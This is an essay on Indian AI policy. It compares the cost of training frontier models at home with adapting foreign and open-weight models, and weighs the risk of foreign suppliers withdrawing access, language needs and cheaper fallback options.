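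The Bank's examples are mostly small, specific applications. Bhashini and AI4Bharat help people use services in Indian languages, DIKSHA personalises school lessons, and a chatbot answers questions about PM-KISAN, a government programme that pays farmers. Another system screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. According to Belinga, many promising applications in education and health operate only in particular states or are still at the project stage.

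In its annual Economic Survey for 2025–26, India's finance ministry similarly favours using AI widely and adapting open models, while spending selectively at the frontier. According to the survey's AI chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, people can use AI tools widely, but the frontier remains "highly concentrated". Training advanced models takes ever more capital, computing power, data and energy, which favours a small number of companies.

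The money Indians pay foreign developers is a weak objection to this approach, at least for now. At the rate Dhruvaraj cites for April to June 2026, Indians spend about $45 million a year on ChatGPT. Even the World Bank's lowest estimate, 0.1 percentage points, would be worth about $4 billion annually after just one year. Business spending on foreign models would raise the $45 million figure, and prices could rise once firms depend on those models, but the gap is very large.

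### How much a model costs to train

The cost argument is much stronger for frontier models than for smaller ones. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing that training requires:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Sarvam-105B uses about 10 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so its training required about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If an Nvidia H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take about 500,000 GPU-hours. At the IndiaAI Mission's unsubsidised price of 140 rupees an hour, it would cost 70 million rupees, or about $700,000.

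A training run 1,000 times as large, an illustrative scale for a frontier model, would cost about $700 million at the same price, roughly two-thirds of the Mission's five-year budget. Neither training cost includes salaries, data or failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. A frontier developer also has to spend again soon, because competitors release better models within months.

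India can therefore afford to train several models of Sarvam's size without giving up much else. A state-funded attempt to match the leading American companies would compete for public money with schools, clinics and the wider use of AI that Belinga recommends.

### When a foreign model disappears

The best argument for spending more is that foreign suppliers or their governments can withdraw access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

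An insurer in Mumbai that processed claims with one of these models would have had to switch to another at short notice. Its engineers would have had to rewrite instructions and check that the replacement handled old claims correctly. For most businesses, this would have been expensive and annoying but manageable, because the order covered two models and lasted less than three weeks. An order that covered every American developer for a year would do far more damage. The June case makes such an order easier to imagine, but is little evidence of how likely one is.

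An Indian frontier programme would have been of limited help in June, because no Indian model was close to the two that Anthropic withdrew. The insurer only needed a replacement good enough to keep processing claims, which could have been a smaller Indian model, an open-weight model on servers in India, or a service from a second foreign company. For this purpose, a tested substitute is more useful than a national model that is nearly as good as the best but that nobody has connected to the insurer's systems.

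Training models at home also leaves India dependent on foreign chips. Restricting chip exports would affect India more slowly than withdrawing a model, because GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep running. Over several years, it would become harder to add GPUs or replace old ones.

### Raghavan's "digital colony"

Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam objects to foreign models even when access is secure. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November, he said Indians were "exporting data and importing intelligence", as colonial India had exported cotton and imported cloth. According to Business Standard, he argued that foreign developers train on Indian users' queries, which improves their models and attracts more users.

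The comparison with cotton fails in one respect, because a company can send data abroad and keep a copy, while a bale of cotton shipped to Manchester is no longer available to a weaver in India. Business contracts also often forbid developers to train on customers' data. Raghavan's argument about learning from use is stronger. A developer can use millions of conversations to find where its model misunderstands people, and an Indian company without those users has to find out some other way.

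He also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Sarvam sells Indian models. That does not make it wrong, but Sarvam offers mostly Chinese models on Token Factory, which suggests that even its founders see foreign models as useful.

Language is a better reason to build in India. Almost 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language, according to Raghavan, who expects most Indians to use it mainly by voice. The World Bank's report confirms that a few languages dominate AI training data. A developer in California has little reason to spend money on Santali, which has several million speakers but few customers who would pay in dollars.

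Still, serving people who prefer their own language does not require a frontier model. Raghavan acknowledges that existing models have become better at Indian languages, and Bhashini and AI4Bharat show that smaller, specialised systems can also help. Training from scratch has a clear advantage where an existing model splits Indian words into too many tokens, because that is hard to change after training. This is a reason to build mid-sized Indian models such as Sarvam's, which India can afford.

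### Open-weight models and their successors

Open-weight models remove part of the dependence. If a hospital in Patna adapted a foreign model to read doctors' notes in Hindi and ran it on its own server, an order like the one in June could not switch it off.

Its position in three years is less certain. The World Bank's report finds that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020, and warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. If developers stopped releasing weights, the hospital could keep using its old model to read notes, since the task changes little. A company that uses AI to defend computer networks would find it harder to keep using an old model, because attackers would have newer ones.

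Adapting models also requires people who know how they work, so Deloitte's finding of weak technical expertise is a problem for Belinga's approach as well as Raghavan's. Training a few models in India could help produce such people, even if most users ended up choosing foreign models. This benefit is hard to quantify, and it depends on engineers moving between companies and sharing what they learn.

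### Resilience and duplicated costs

The trade-off that Frost and colleagues describe, between resilience and duplicated fixed costs, resembles a decision about insurance. A domestic substitute is worth its cost if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance of losing foreign access in a given year, L is the loss that would follow, r is the share of that loss the substitute would prevent, and C is what the substitute costs each year.

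An example with invented figures shows why a modest fallback can be good value when an attempt to match the best models is not. Suppose an interruption would cost Indian users $2 billion. A mid-sized Indian model that could prevent half of the loss for $100 million a year would be worth paying for if the chance of an interruption were above 10 per cent a year. A frontier model that prevented 90 per cent of the loss for $1 billion a year would be worth paying for only if the chance were above 56 per cent. The example leaves out any income or skills that the models bring.

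The case for the fallback becomes stronger as more firms use AI, because L grows. Only 3.5 per cent of Indian firms pay for AI, so an interruption today would probably hurt a few large companies and IT exporters most. If adoption spreads as Belinga hopes, an interruption could also affect hospitals, banks and government offices.

Cheaper protection is also available. Frost and colleagues recommend common technical standards and the use of several cloud providers, which make it easier to change supplier. The World Bank also advises developing countries to ensure their national systems work with several platforms and providers. An Indian ministry could require every AI service it buys to run on at least two models and test the switch once a year. This would have been enough in June, but it would not help against an order that stopped every foreign supplier.

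### Chosen companies or a wider industry

If the state pays for models, it still has to decide whom to support. Funding one developer can produce a working model quickly, as it did with Sarvam. But Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's criticism of the government implies that such funding may not produce the suppliers, researchers and customers that would allow other companies to follow.

India's weaknesses outside AI support their view. An International Monetary Fund analysis covered by ETV Bharat found that India spends less on research and development than the average emerging economy in the G20, and that few of its firms do any. It also found that Indian firms make limited use of foreign technology and that smaller ones struggle to grow. Weak demand for the IndiaAI Mission's GPUs also suggests that a lack of cheap computing is no longer the main obstacle for many developers. More research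 grants, and government contracts open to any company, might now achieve more than giving the same developers more GPUs.

But a wider industry takes years to build and would give little protection if a foreign supplier withdrew next month. The two approaches can be combined because mid-sized models are fairly cheap. The government could pay for one or two as a fallback, let users choose foreign models for everything else, and spend most of its money on skills and adoption.

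Independent tests could show how much of that fallback needs to be Indian. Researchers could adapt a good foreign open-weight model to Odia or Santali and compare it with Sarvam's on the same medical, legal and farming questions, at the same cost per answer. If the adapted model did as well, the government could justify supporting Indian developers for their expertise and as insurance, but not by claiming that only they can serve Indian languages.
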